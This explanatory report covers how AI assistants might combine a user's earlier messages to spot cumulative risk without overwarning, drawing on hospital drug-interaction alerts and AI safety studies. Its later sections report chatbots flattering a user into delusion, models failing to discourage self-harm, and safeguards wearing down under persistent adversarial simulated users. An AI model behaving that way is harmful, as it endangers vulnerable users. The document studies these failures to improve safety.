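# Weighing a user's successive requests for combined risk without causing alert fatigue

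## Background: combined risk and ignored warnings

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer one message at a time, but several messages that are each harmless alone can add up to a serious risk. If an assistant warned at every sign of trouble, its users would learn to skip the warnings. Hospitals have had both problems for decades. Their prescribing software checks for dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss many of its warnings. That experience is a useful but limited guide to designing AI assistants.

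### Four messages in four days

On Monday a user with a sore back asks an assistant how much ibuprofen to take. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of painkillers that includes several sold without a prescription. Most adults can take it, and NHS 111 Wales suggests it for back pain while noting that it may not suit everyone. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* gives the usual dose as one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart and ideally with food, for the shortest time needed.

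On Tuesday the user mentions taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and asks what to do about a tablet forgotten at breakfast. This also has a standard answer. The NHS's *Lisinopril* page advises taking the tablet now unless the next dose is nearly due, and never taking two to catch up. On Wednesday the user mentions also taking a diuretic, or "water tablet", and asks why it means so many trips to the bathroom. *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from the New Zealand health information service Healthify, explains that diuretics rid the body of salt and water by increasing the amount of urine.

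On Thursday the user has been sick several times overnight and asks whether to keep taking the ibuprofen.

An assistant that saw only this last message could give a correct but incomplete reply by telling the user to stop the NSAID until the vomiting is over. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Medication sick day guidance* (2026), a leaflet for patients, lists NSAIDs among the medicines to pause during an illness that causes dehydration, and two episodes of vomiting are enough to count. The list also includes diuretics and ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, so it covers all three of this user's drugs, although the user asked about only one.

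A good reply would therefore bring up the other two. It would suggest calling a pharmacist or doctor that day rather than simply order the user to stop them, because the leaflet's advice is to pause the medicines agreed beforehand with a professional and to ask if unsure. It could add that people usually restart after 24 to 48 hours of eating and drinking normally, without taking extra tablets for the missed doses.

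A reply to Thursday's message alone would also get the advice about restarting wrong. "Start again when you are well" is reasonable for the lisinopril and the diuretic but bad advice for the ibuprofen. The two prescribed drugs are safe together, but adding an anti-inflammatory can damage the kidneys, as Healthify warns. This user needs to ask about a different painkiller.

The first three messages contained everything the assistant needed to give the better reply. They are part of the *cumulative context*, which is everything an assistant knows from a user's earlier messages and conversations that bears on the present request. The example is invented but plausible, since OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day.

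Now suppose the assistant had been cautious from the start. On Monday it ends its answer with all the conditions that can make ibuprofen unsuitable. On Tuesday it adds the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril. The NHS list has nine entries, including ibuprofen and diuretics alongside antidepressants, antibiotics and medicines for asthma. Wednesday's answer ends with a similar list for the diuretic. Every item is accurate, and by Tuesday the assistant has warned the user about ibuprofen, but the user probably hasn't noticed. By Thursday the user may well have stopped reading the last paragraph of each reply, which is where the important warning would be.

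### Three kinds of combined risk

The user with the sore back is in danger from a combination of facts. Nobody means any harm. The user does not know that these facts together create a risk, which is an easy mistake to make with a painkiller sold in supermarkets. A warning can largely solve this problem because it gives the missing knowledge to the person at risk, who wants it and can act on it. The facts are also fairly easy to check, since the user either takes lisinopril or does not, and published guidance covers what follows.

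A build-up of distress is a different kind of combined risk. Suppose someone writes one evening about losing a job, a few days later about not sleeping and being a burden on the family, and then asks how to find a new home for a dog. The last question may be ordinary, or the person may be settling their affairs before a suicide attempt. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that seems ordinary or ambiguous can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation.

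A pharmacist's kind of warning does little for this person, who already knows the danger. OpenAI lists other ways for the model to respond. It can try to calm the situation, give the details of a crisis service, encourage contact with someone the user trusts, and withhold information that would make an attempt easier. However, people can also learn to skip repeated offers of help.

The remaining kind is a build-up of signs that the user intends to harm somebody else. For example, a user rages about a former partner for a week and then asks when the evening class at a particular gym finishes. A warning is close to useless here because the former partner never sees the conversation, and the user already knows about the danger. It might also teach the user to word the next question more carefully. The assistant can withhold the useful detail and try to de-escalate. It could conceivably also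 bring in a third party, though that has its own difficulties.

These differences limit how far the hospital evidence applies. An interaction checker uses facts about drugs, not about anyone's intentions, so its record applies most directly to users like the one with the sore back. Hospitals' findings about people ignoring repeated messages probably apply more widely than their findings about which messages help. Explaining which medicines are dangerous together protects a user who is taking them by accident but could be the wrong response to a user in despair, so an assistant that has correctly spotted a combination still has to work out which kind it is.

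### What an interaction checker does

A *drug-drug interaction* occurs when one drug changes the effect or danger of another taken with it. Hospitals look for interactions with *clinical decision support*, software that checks a clinician's orders or notes and gives advice or warnings. Before a doctor's order goes through, the software searches a database for known interactions between the new drug and those the patient already takes. If it finds one that the hospital has chosen to flag, it displays a message. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the message describes the interaction and the harm it could do, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

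In the United States, software must check for drug-drug and drug-allergy interactions to be certified for computerized provider order entry (CPOE). *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), sets out the requirement that the warning appear before the clinician completes the order. The severity level of interaction warnings must also be adjustable, but only by designated users or through an administrator's settings, so a hospital can reduce the number of warnings but an ordinary prescriber generally cannot.

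The checker can use only what is on its lists. ONC expects checks only on structured data, meaning entries in coded fields, and does not require a check when someone merely reviews or updates the medication list. ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025) cautions that an order typed as free text will not set off an interaction check. The checker will also miss ibuprofen bought at a supermarket unless someone has recorded it. By contrast, a user may well mention the ibuprofen to an AI assistant, but in loose prose, and may be misremembering the drug's name or asking on behalf of a parent.

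An *alert* is a message from a safety system that warns a person of possible danger. An *interruptive alert* is one that the person must acknowledge before work can continue, typically a box in the middle of the screen. A *passive alert* appears on the screen, but the person can leave it unread. The same advice can take either form. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built two versions of a recommendation to prescribe an ACE inhibitor for heart failure, one that appeared while the clinician was entering orders and one that stayed in a sidebar. A *hard stop* blocks the action, and the clinician cannot simply dismiss it.

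An interruption is meant to make the user notice and respond. Chaparro, Beus and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support Stewardship*, describe two drawbacks: it immediately disrupts the task and adds to mental load, and over time it makes clinicians less receptive to later alerts. A chat has no pop-up box, but its warnings can still be loosely divided into interruptive and passive ones. An assistant interrupts the user when it asks about other medicines before it will give a dose of ibuprofen, whereas a closing line about consulting a pharmacist is passive and easy to miss.

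An *override* is a decision to go ahead with an action despite an alert. Overrides are often justified. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013), a report from a workshop of European researchers, gives the example of a warning that two drugs together may cause excessive sedation. The warning could matter a great deal in general practice, but it is meaningless in an operating theatre, where the patient is under anaesthetic and the anaesthetist is right to carry on. An *inappropriate override* is one that expert reviewers judge to have been wrong for that case. AHRQ's *Overriding drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* notes that clinicians override interaction alerts very often, but that alone does not show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault.

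*Alert fatigue* is reduced attention to alerts, including important ones, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, but users' frustration with repeated alerts was described as early as 1968, in a remark about one of the first computerized ordering systems that Chaparro and colleagues quote. According to the remark, the user is very impressed the first time a drug-interaction message appears, annoyed by the tenth, and by the twentieth "insulted and frustrated" at a computer that keeps repeating what he already knows. The danger is that users who get used to ignoring useless alerts will ignore useful ones too. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), calls the result paradoxical because alerts added for safety can raise the chance that patients are harmed.

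### Two errors, and why they trade off

A system that checks for combined risk can miss a dangerous combination or give a needless warning. How often it makes each error depends on where the designer sets the *threshold*, the amount of evidence the system requires before it issues a warning. The *base rate* is how common the danger is among all cases, before anyone has looked at a signal. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that point to a real danger.

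Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 conversations about medicines contain a dangerous combination, a base rate of one in a thousand. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, or 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of about 8%, or one alert in twelve. On a ward where one patient in ten has a dangerous combination, about ten in eleven of the same detector's alerts would be real, because the base rate is higher.

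Ten people in the first group still go unwarned, so the designer lowers the threshold. If the detector now catches 99 of the 100 but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations, the nine extra catches come with 3,996 more needless warnings, about 444 for each, and only about one alert in fifty is real. Lowering the threshold usually adds needless warnings because weak signs of danger turn up in many harmless conversations too. Coleman and colleagues say that striving for high sensitivity, the share of real dangers that a system flags, inevitably means more alerts. Raising the threshold again would reduce needless warnings but leave more of the endangered users unwarned.

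Alert fatigue makes the trade-off worse than it appears from these figures, which are based on users reading every warning. If users received so many warnings that they read only half, they would see about 50 of the 99 real ones. With the stricter detector, they would see 90 if they still read every warning.

For the other two kinds of combined risk, a needless reaction does more than waste attention. A grieving user who gets a crisis script in reply to a question about dogs, or a novelist whom the assistant treats as a stalker, doesn't get the help they came for and may feel accused. OpenAI says it aims to connect the relevant signals when they matter "without overreacting in ordinary conversations."

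The trade-off is strict only while the information stays the same. Coleman and colleagues point out that a checker can become more discriminating by using facts about the individual patient, such as laboratory results and other illnesses, and that some systems do well on both counts while others do badly on both. Cumulative context can similarly help an assistant. If it sees only a question about ibuprofen, it must warn everyone who asks or no one. With more context, it can warn the user who also takes lisinopril and a diuretic and cannot keep water down, and leave most of the others alone. But a longer record also contains more combinations that might look alarming. Going from three drugs to ten, for example, raises the number of pairs to check from three to forty-five.

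## How drug-interaction checkers combine risks

### One pair at a time

A drug-interaction checker runs when someone enters an order. Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a hospital patient who already takes lisinopril and a diuretic. The software pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's current list, so it checks ibuprofen with lisinopril and ibuprofen with the diuretic. It looks up each pair in a knowledge base, a database of known interactions that hospitals often license from a specialist company. Each entry includes a severity label. If the label reaches the hospital's threshold for showing warnings, the doctor gets an alert, and if both pairs reach it, the doctor gets two.

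A list of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each drug pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Hospital patients can easily reach such numbers. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, used records from an Arizona hospital where patients who stayed at least a day started an average of 32 courses of medication per visit. Thirty-two different drugs taken at once would make 496 pairs, but the real number is smaller because some courses repeat a drug and others follow one another.

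Interaction checkers treat a renewal as a new order. When a patient on eleven drugs renews one of them, the software checks it against the other ten, and the doctor gets the same alerts as last time unless someone has programmed the system to account for the earlier override. Renewing all eleven drugs one by one takes 110 lookups for 55 pairs, since each pair is checked twice, once when each drug is renewed. Chou and colleagues found that one patient could also set off several alerts for the same pair on the same day, and they counted two simultaneous orders for a drug separately if the dosing directions differed.

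According to Chou and colleagues, current systems largely check the active ingredient and don't account for the dose, the timing, the patient or whether the drug is a tablet or an injection. Some rules apply to a whole class of drugs. Knowledge-base vendors know that users complain of too many alerts, but they also worry about omitting a warning that someone needed. Chou and colleagues cite work by Seidling and colleagues in which more than half of the interaction alerts for statins, which lower cholesterol, were inappropriate because the software had not considered the statin dose.

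### Three drugs and the kidney

Pairwise lookup can also miss a danger that appears only when a patient takes three drugs together. Researchers have measured one such danger, from combining ibuprofen, lisinopril and a diuretic.

Each of the kidney's tiny filters needs enough pressure between the small vessel that brings blood in and the one that carries it out. A diuretic reduces the fluid in the circulation, ibuprofen narrows the incoming vessel, and lisinopril widens the outgoing one. A patient on ibuprofen and a diuretic can usually keep the pressure up because the body tightens the outgoing vessel. A patient on ibuprofen and lisinopril normally has enough fluid to manage. In a patient on all three drugs, neither safeguard works well, because lisinopril blocks the tightening and the diuretic reduces the fluid.

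In *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers* (2013), Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues propose this explanation for what they found in the records of 487,372 British patients on blood-pressure drugs. Over an average of almost six years, 2,215 of these patients were hospitalized with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers matched each of them with up to ten similar patients who were not, and compared the drugs the two groups had taken. To isolate the effect of NSAID painkillers, they compared people who took one alongside their blood-pressure drugs with people who took the same kinds of blood-pressure drugs without one.

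Adding an NSAID to one type of blood-pressure drug, either a diuretic or a drug like lisinopril, did not raise the overall rate of kidney injury. Adding it to both raised the rate by 31% (95% confidence interval 12% to 53%). The increase was 82% in the first 30 days and disappeared after 90 days. The user with the sore back has only just started ibuprofen and is therefore in the most dangerous period. Vomiting probably raises the risk further by removing more fluid, although the study did not measure that.

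These data are observational and do not rule out a risk from the pairs. The estimated risk for a diuretic plus an NSAID was also 46% higher in the first 30 days, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. An accompanying editorial, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Triple mix of blood pressure drugs and painkillers linked to kidney problems* (2013), said "the jury is still out" on whether double combinations are safe. The records also left out ibuprofen bought without a prescription, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. The finding for the triple combination has held up better. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026) treats the added risk as established and examines which drugs contribute most to it.

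A pairwise checker handles the combination of ibuprofen and two blood-pressure drugs badly. If it shows alerts for both ibuprofen pairs, it also warns about the many patients who take ibuprofen with only one of the blood-pressure drugs, and neither alert mentions the third drug. If the hospital turns both alerts off because each pair is fairly safe, the checker gives no warning about the dangerous three-drug combination.

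Even a perfect three-drug rule would produce mostly needless warnings. Kidney injury led to about 7 hospital admissions per 10,000 patients per year in this cohort. If people on both blood-pressure drugs had that average rate, an 82% increase lasting a month would mean about one extra admission per 21,000 people who added an NSAID. The true risk is probably higher, because people on two such drugs tend to be sicker and the study excluded anyone with existing kidney disease.

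Hospitals could add three-drug combinations to the knowledge base, but a list of ten drugs contains 120 of them, and researchers have studied very few. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* calls for more research on interactions among three or more drugs. Designers have found ways to assess a patient's whole drug list without an entry for every combination.

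### Adding up doses

The simplest method is to add up the doses of each drug. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is safe for most adults at up to 4 grams a day and can damage the liver above that. Someone who takes two 500 mg tablets four times a day is at the limit, and two doses of a cold remedy containing 500 mg each would bring the total to 5 grams. Each dose is fine on its own, and an interaction database doesn't help because both products contain the same drug. The software has to convert each product into milligrams of paracetamol and keep a running total.

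A Swiss hospital built software to detect paracetamol overdoses. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) evaluates its use throughout 2017. Every five minutes, the software looked for newly recorded doses and added up all doses from the previous 24 hours. It raised an alert if the total passed 4 grams or 60 mg per kilogram of body weight, if two doses were less than four hours apart, or if the patient's weight was missing or more than two weeks old.

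The result was 64,921 alerts in a year, or 178 a day. More than half concerned only the missing or outdated weights, and just 236 were for totals above 5 grams. A pharmacist spent about half an hour each working day reviewing the alerts, which doctors did not see, and sent the doctors 532 recommendations, about one for every 122 alerts. Doctors accepted 78% of the recommendations whose outcome the researchers could follow. Doctors therefore received few messages, and most were relevant, but only because the pharmacist sorted the alerts first. The study had no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show whether overdoses became rarer.

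Even simply adding up doses led to errors. If a nurse gives an 8 o'clock dose ten minutes early, five doses can fall within 24 hours although the patient is on the normal schedule, and small shifts like this caused many false alarms. The software also undercounted doses, because nurses could record a dose up to an hour before giving it. If they did, the software left the dose out of the total because the patient had not yet taken it, and did not check the record again. This is partly why it caught only 28% of the patients who received between 4 and 5 grams in a day, compared with 34 of the 39 who received more than 5.

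Most of the paracetamol overdoses happened on a day when staff switched a patient from a drip to tablets. Fewer than 3% were due to a second paracetamol product or an additional as-needed prescription. That figure is probably a poor guide to what happens at home, where people choose their own cold remedies and no nurse keeps a record.

### Burden scores

Contributions to a risk are harder to add when they are of different kinds. A *burden score* combines the contributions of several drugs or conditions to one risk into a single number. The best-studied example concerns the QT interval, the time on a heart tracing (ECG) that the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. If this interval becomes too long, the patient can develop torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. More than 50 medicines available in the United States can lengthen the interval,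 including some common antibiotics and antipsychotics. A pairwise checker tends to raise an alert for any two of these medicines, regardless of the patient.

In *Effectiveness of a Clinical Decision Support System* (2014), Tisdale, Jaynes and colleagues tested alerts that used a score instead. In the table, QTc is the QT interval corrected for heart rate.

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 68 or over | 1 |
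| Female sex | 1 |
| Loop diuretic (a strong type of water tablet) | 1 |
| Blood potassium of 3.5 mEq/L or less | 2 |
| QTc of 450 milliseconds or more on admission | 2 |
| Acute heart attack | 2 |
| Sepsis | 3 |
| Heart failure | 3 |
| One QT-prolonging drug | 3 |
| Two or more QT-prolonging drugs | 3 more |

The maximum score is 21. A score below 7 is low risk, 7 to 10 is moderate and 11 or more is high. A 70-year-old woman who takes a loop diuretic, has low potassium and receives one QT-prolonging drug scores 8. A second such drug raises her score to 11. Correcting her potassium would lower it to 9, so the score can also help identify an alternative to cancelling the drug.

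*Development and validation of a risk score to predict QT interval prolongation* (2013) describes how the same group derived the weights from 900 patients in cardiac units, then tested the score on 300 others. The QT interval became dangerously long in 15% of the low-risk patients, 37% of the moderate-risk patients and 73% of the high-risk patients.

For the alert study, the researchers compared 1,200 patients admitted to two cardiac units in Indianapolis before the system went live with 1,200 admitted afterwards. When a pharmacist entered an order for a QT-prolonging drug and the patient's score was at least 7, an alert showed the score and the factors behind it. More than half of the patients had low scores, so they could receive one of these drugs without an alert. The system produced 470 alerts in about seven months. Pharmacists and doctors overrode 82% of them, somewhat less than the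 90% or more common elsewhere. Some overrides came with extra monitoring or treatment for low potassium. The alerts led to 84 drug orders being cancelled.

Whether patients benefited is less clear. The odds of QT prolongation fell by 35% after statistical adjustment, but the unadjusted share of patients affected fell only from 28% to 26%, which could easily be chance. Some adjustment was reasonable because the two groups differed in age, sex and illness, but a result that depends so heavily on it is weak evidence. Staff had also received training about QT risks before the alerts began. No cases of torsades de pointes occurred in either period.

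A much larger study found no benefit from a simpler alert. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Rosenberg, 2025) analysed 178,097 hospital stays in Colorado, where the alert appeared if any earlier ECG had shown a QTc of at least 500 milliseconds. It appeared in 8.4% of stays, and the patients it flagged had about 2.3 times the odds of QT prolongation. Yet the risk was no lower after the hospitals introduced the alerts than before. Rosenberg concludes that finding high-risk patients is not enough to justify an alert system, which seems right, since someone must also be able to do something useful with the warning.

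A score can also be much less useful for patients unlike those it was developed on. In a Munich hospital, Steinbrech, Amann and colleagues (2026), in *Tisdale-score-based risk stratification of QTc prolongations in hospitalized patients*, applied the Tisdale score to people receiving a group of antifungal drugs. Of the 149 cases with a follow-up ECG, seven had a dangerously long QT interval, and all seven had scored as moderate or high risk. But so had about 70% of the others, so only 6.5% of the warnings were correct. The lower base rate explains much of this, since QT prolongation affected under 5% of the Munich patients but about 30% of the Indianapolis patients used to develop the score. Recent results elsewhere are mixed. *QTc interval prolongation in ICU patients* found no significant link between score and outcome among 75 intensive-care patients in Pakistan, while *QTc Interval Prolongation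 and Associated Drug Therapy in Hospitalized Older Adults* reports that the score separates high from low risk well.

### Filtering with the patient's record

Another approach keeps the pairwise lookup but checks the patient's record before alerting anyone. Chou and colleagues chose eight interactions whose alerts doctors at the Arizona hospital had overridden more than 1,000 times each in three months. Pharmacists who specialize in interactions then wrote a decision tree for each. For potassium supplements combined with a potassium-sparing diuretic, the tree uses the diuretic dose and the patient's latest potassium level. Each path ends in one of three recommendations: avoid the combination, usually avoid it or reduce the risk, or take no special precautions.

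The researchers ran the trees on three months of old records. Simple pairwise checking would have produced 3,020 alerts for these interactions, and the trees removed 52% of them. The share removed varied widely between drug combinations. The trees removed only 4 of 468 alerts for the blood thinner warfarin with an antidepressant, and rated most of the rest as combinations to avoid. They removed all 849 alerts for the antidepressant citalopram with another QT-prolonging drug.

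That last result is somewhat suspect. If citalopram counts as a QT-prolonging drug, as it did in Munich, these patients start with 6 points on the Tisdale score, and those who are female or at least 68 reach the moderate band. It would be surprising if none of the 849 did. The two methods seem to rate the same danger differently, and the Arizona study cannot show which is right because nobody checked whether the patients whose alerts were removed came to harm.

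Chou and colleagues also summarize evidence from systems in use. Muylle and colleagues restricted alerts about potassium-raising combinations to patients with a recent potassium level of at least 5 mmol/L. Interruptive alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in how often patients developed high potassium. Daniels and colleagues made 30% of their hospital's interaction alerts more specific to the patient and suppressed another 16.5%, and the override rate dropped from 93.9% to 46.8%. This drop suggests that the remaining alerts were more relevant, but it does not prove that patients were safer.

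Two trials found little or no benefit, which their designs may explain. Duke and colleagues displayed the patient's latest laboratory values inside the alert but did not use them to decide who should get one, and doctors followed the advice no more often. Beeler and colleagues did tailor their potassium alerts to the patient, but every alert was passive, so doctors may have missed the important ones. Patient data seem to help more when used to remove alerts than when used only to add text to them.

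A filter also needs a rule for missing patient data. The Swiss paracetamol system raised an alert whenever it lacked a recent weight, and those alerts outnumbered all the others. Steinbrech and colleagues followed the usual practice for QT scores and treated missing values as normal, which avoids needless alerts but could miss a patient in danger. An AI assistant will face this choice constantly because few users will mention their potassium level, but it can at least ask about other medicines or kidney disease.

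### Scoring a person's prescriptions

These methods all combine facts about drugs and illnesses, but NarxCare, a commercial product from Bamboo Health, also draws conclusions from how a person obtains drugs. Its data come from prescription drug monitoring programs, which *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* describes as state-run systems that track all opioids dispensed to outpatients. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US programs have adopted NarxCare. A doctor or pharmacist can therefore see prescriptions written by others, which a checker limited to one hospital's records would miss.

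NarxCare condenses a patient's prescription history into an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, the score reflects the patient's opioids, sedatives and stimulants, their doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. NarxCare's developer published a technical description in September 2023. It had trained the model on data from more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of an unintentional overdose and 500,000 patients who did not.

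Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from that description, using Californian monitoring records and a national database of insurance claims. The company had reported a positive predictive value of 75%. None of the rebuilt models exceeded 32%, and the lowest value was 1%. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the company's figure from what it has published, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove it wrong. Their models predicted treatment for opioid addiction or a diagnosis of opioid-related harm, whereas the original predicted death, and the company may use steps that it has not disclosed. Even if the figure is correct for the training data, the predictive value would probably be lower among everyone with a monitored prescription. About one person in a hundred in the training data had died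 of an overdose, and the proportion is probably much lower in that wider group.

Some independent evidence supports the score. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies, covering patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, in which the score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes. It performed about as well as simpler lists of warning signs. They found no study of whether using the score reduces overdoses or harms patients.

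The main complaint is that doctors and pharmacists refuse people pain treatment because of their scores. Wang and colleagues describe mounting reports of this, particularly from marginalized groups, but neither they nor McElfresh and colleagues can say how often it happens. It could happen because someone with several painful conditions may see several specialists and fill prescriptions at more than one pharmacy, which can look much like collecting opioids to misuse. A mistaken score could leave a patient in disabling pain, whereas a mistaken interaction alert usually wastes only a few seconds of a doctor's time.

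Bamboo Health's user guides recommend particular actions for particular ranges of the score, which weakens the company's defence that the scores are only for "raising awareness" and should not be the basis for clinical decisions, a claim McElfresh and colleagues report from its marketing material. They contrast this with STORM, a tool that the US veterans' health service uses for similar risks. STORM's developers specified that a high score should lead to a review of the patient's case, and the screen lists the risk factors along with possible ways to reduce them. The service has also run randomized evaluations of STORM's effect on patients. STORM has faults too, including less accurate predictions for women and for older and non-white veterans, which its developers found through their own checks.

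## How an assistant keeps track of earlier messages

Information a user gave an assistant days or weeks ago can be stored in four places: the conversation the model is reading, a memory carried between conversations, a separate safety record, and the files of the systems and staff that review accounts.

### The conversation itself

Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model reads it again before replying. If the user with the sore back had stayed in one conversation, the model would still have had the exact words about lisinopril and the diuretic when Thursday came. With a new chat each day, it would have seen only the question about vomiting, unless another record supplied the rest. If a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the software has to drop or condense part of it.

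Users can reread their conversations and usually decide how long to keep them, though in company accounts the employer may decide. In its team and company versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

Even when the whole conversation is available, the model may use it badly. In 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. In the company's example, quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a model correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it eventually offers an answer that breaks its safeguards. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* adds that ChatGPT's ability to refer to previous conversations makes it even harder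 to keep safeguards consistent.

Over about a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had released these classifiers publicly as part of research with MIT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on conversations at the time.

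These classifiers scored the assistant's messages, so a system that looked for warning signs only in users' messages could have missed much of the danger. An alert for every flagged message would also have been a poor design, since one alert about the whole conversation would have given a reviewer the same information. But such an alert is useful only if ordinary conversations score much lower, because an assistant that flatters everyone would trigger the classifiers in ordinary conversations too.

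### Longer conversations, weaker safeguards

Researchers measured the effect of conversation length several times in 2026, and the results depend heavily on the model and the user. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request about specialized medical advice or weapons. An automated classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, 38% to 61% of the sixth, and 15% to 44% of the fifty-first.

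The simulated user's later messages were generally milder, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the assistant's earlier concessions made further ones more likely, although a user can still pursue a harmful aim with a mild message.

Most users are not trying to break an assistant's safeguards. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave various models the conversation up to a certain point and scored the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when given 350 more of the earlier messages. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about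 the same amount. The extra messages had no clear effect on how often models actively facilitated harm.

The models in that study were continuing conversations that another model, mostly GPT-4o, had already steered badly, and they might never have reached the same point themselves. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having each model hold its own 16-turn conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusional content in fewer than 5% of turns, against 41% to 61% for four open models. The weaker models still detected distress when it came with a delusion, but they were much less likely to direct the user to help. Their failures increased with how far they had already accepted the user's premises. The two stronger models' results are encouraging, but sixteen turns are very few compared with Brooks's month.

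The number of messages also doesn't fully measure strain. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients talked with three older models for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed script, the models first overstepped a boundary after an average of 9.21 turns, typically by promising that everything would be fine. The average fell to 4.64 turns when the patients adapted their pressure to each reply.

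### Memory between conversations

Many assistants also save short notes, such as that the user is vegetarian, and use them in later conversations. Users can generally view and delete these notes. However, *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) points out that users have trouble telling which notes influenced a particular answer, so they may not realize that a mistaken note is causing harm.

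A memory note replaces the user's words with a program's version of them, which can be inaccurate. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract individual facts from real chat histories, and human annotators judged 83.6% of a sample of 244 to be faithful. This figure is a rough guide, because the annotators often disagreed and newer models may do better. At that rate, if errors were independent, a note containing five facts would be entirely right about 41% of the time.

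Accurate notes would not be enough either. The same researchers built simulated users from 22 people's histories and had them talk to an assistant with memory for 60 sessions, with a mental health crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant's advice matched what the user was ready for less closely than in comparable stretches without a crisis, mainly because it came too early. The assistant also often left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected. The researchers tested a single open model, so the size of the problem may differ in other models.

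Models also bring stored facts into conversations where they do not belong. In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on cases designed to expose such faults. The median failure rate was 53% for bringing memories into unrelated topics and 97% for using them to reinforce the user's biases. In mental health support, according to *MemEvoBench* (2026), an assistant may also treat an early, tentative impression as a settled diagnosis, or use its own past reassurance to play down symptoms that have since worsened. Old notes can therefore make an assistant too cautious or not cautious enough.

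### OpenAI's safety summaries

A separate safety record avoids some of these problems because it can be shorter and more selective than a general memory. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short, temporary notes on safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the model would not write one for the user who combines ibuprofen with lisinopril. OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

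The company intends the summaries for rare, high-risk situations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long ChatGPT should take the summary into account. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general personalization. If the person who felt like a burden on the family opened a new chat to ask about a home for the dog, a summary of the earlier remark could give the model a reason to ask how they are doing.

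OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

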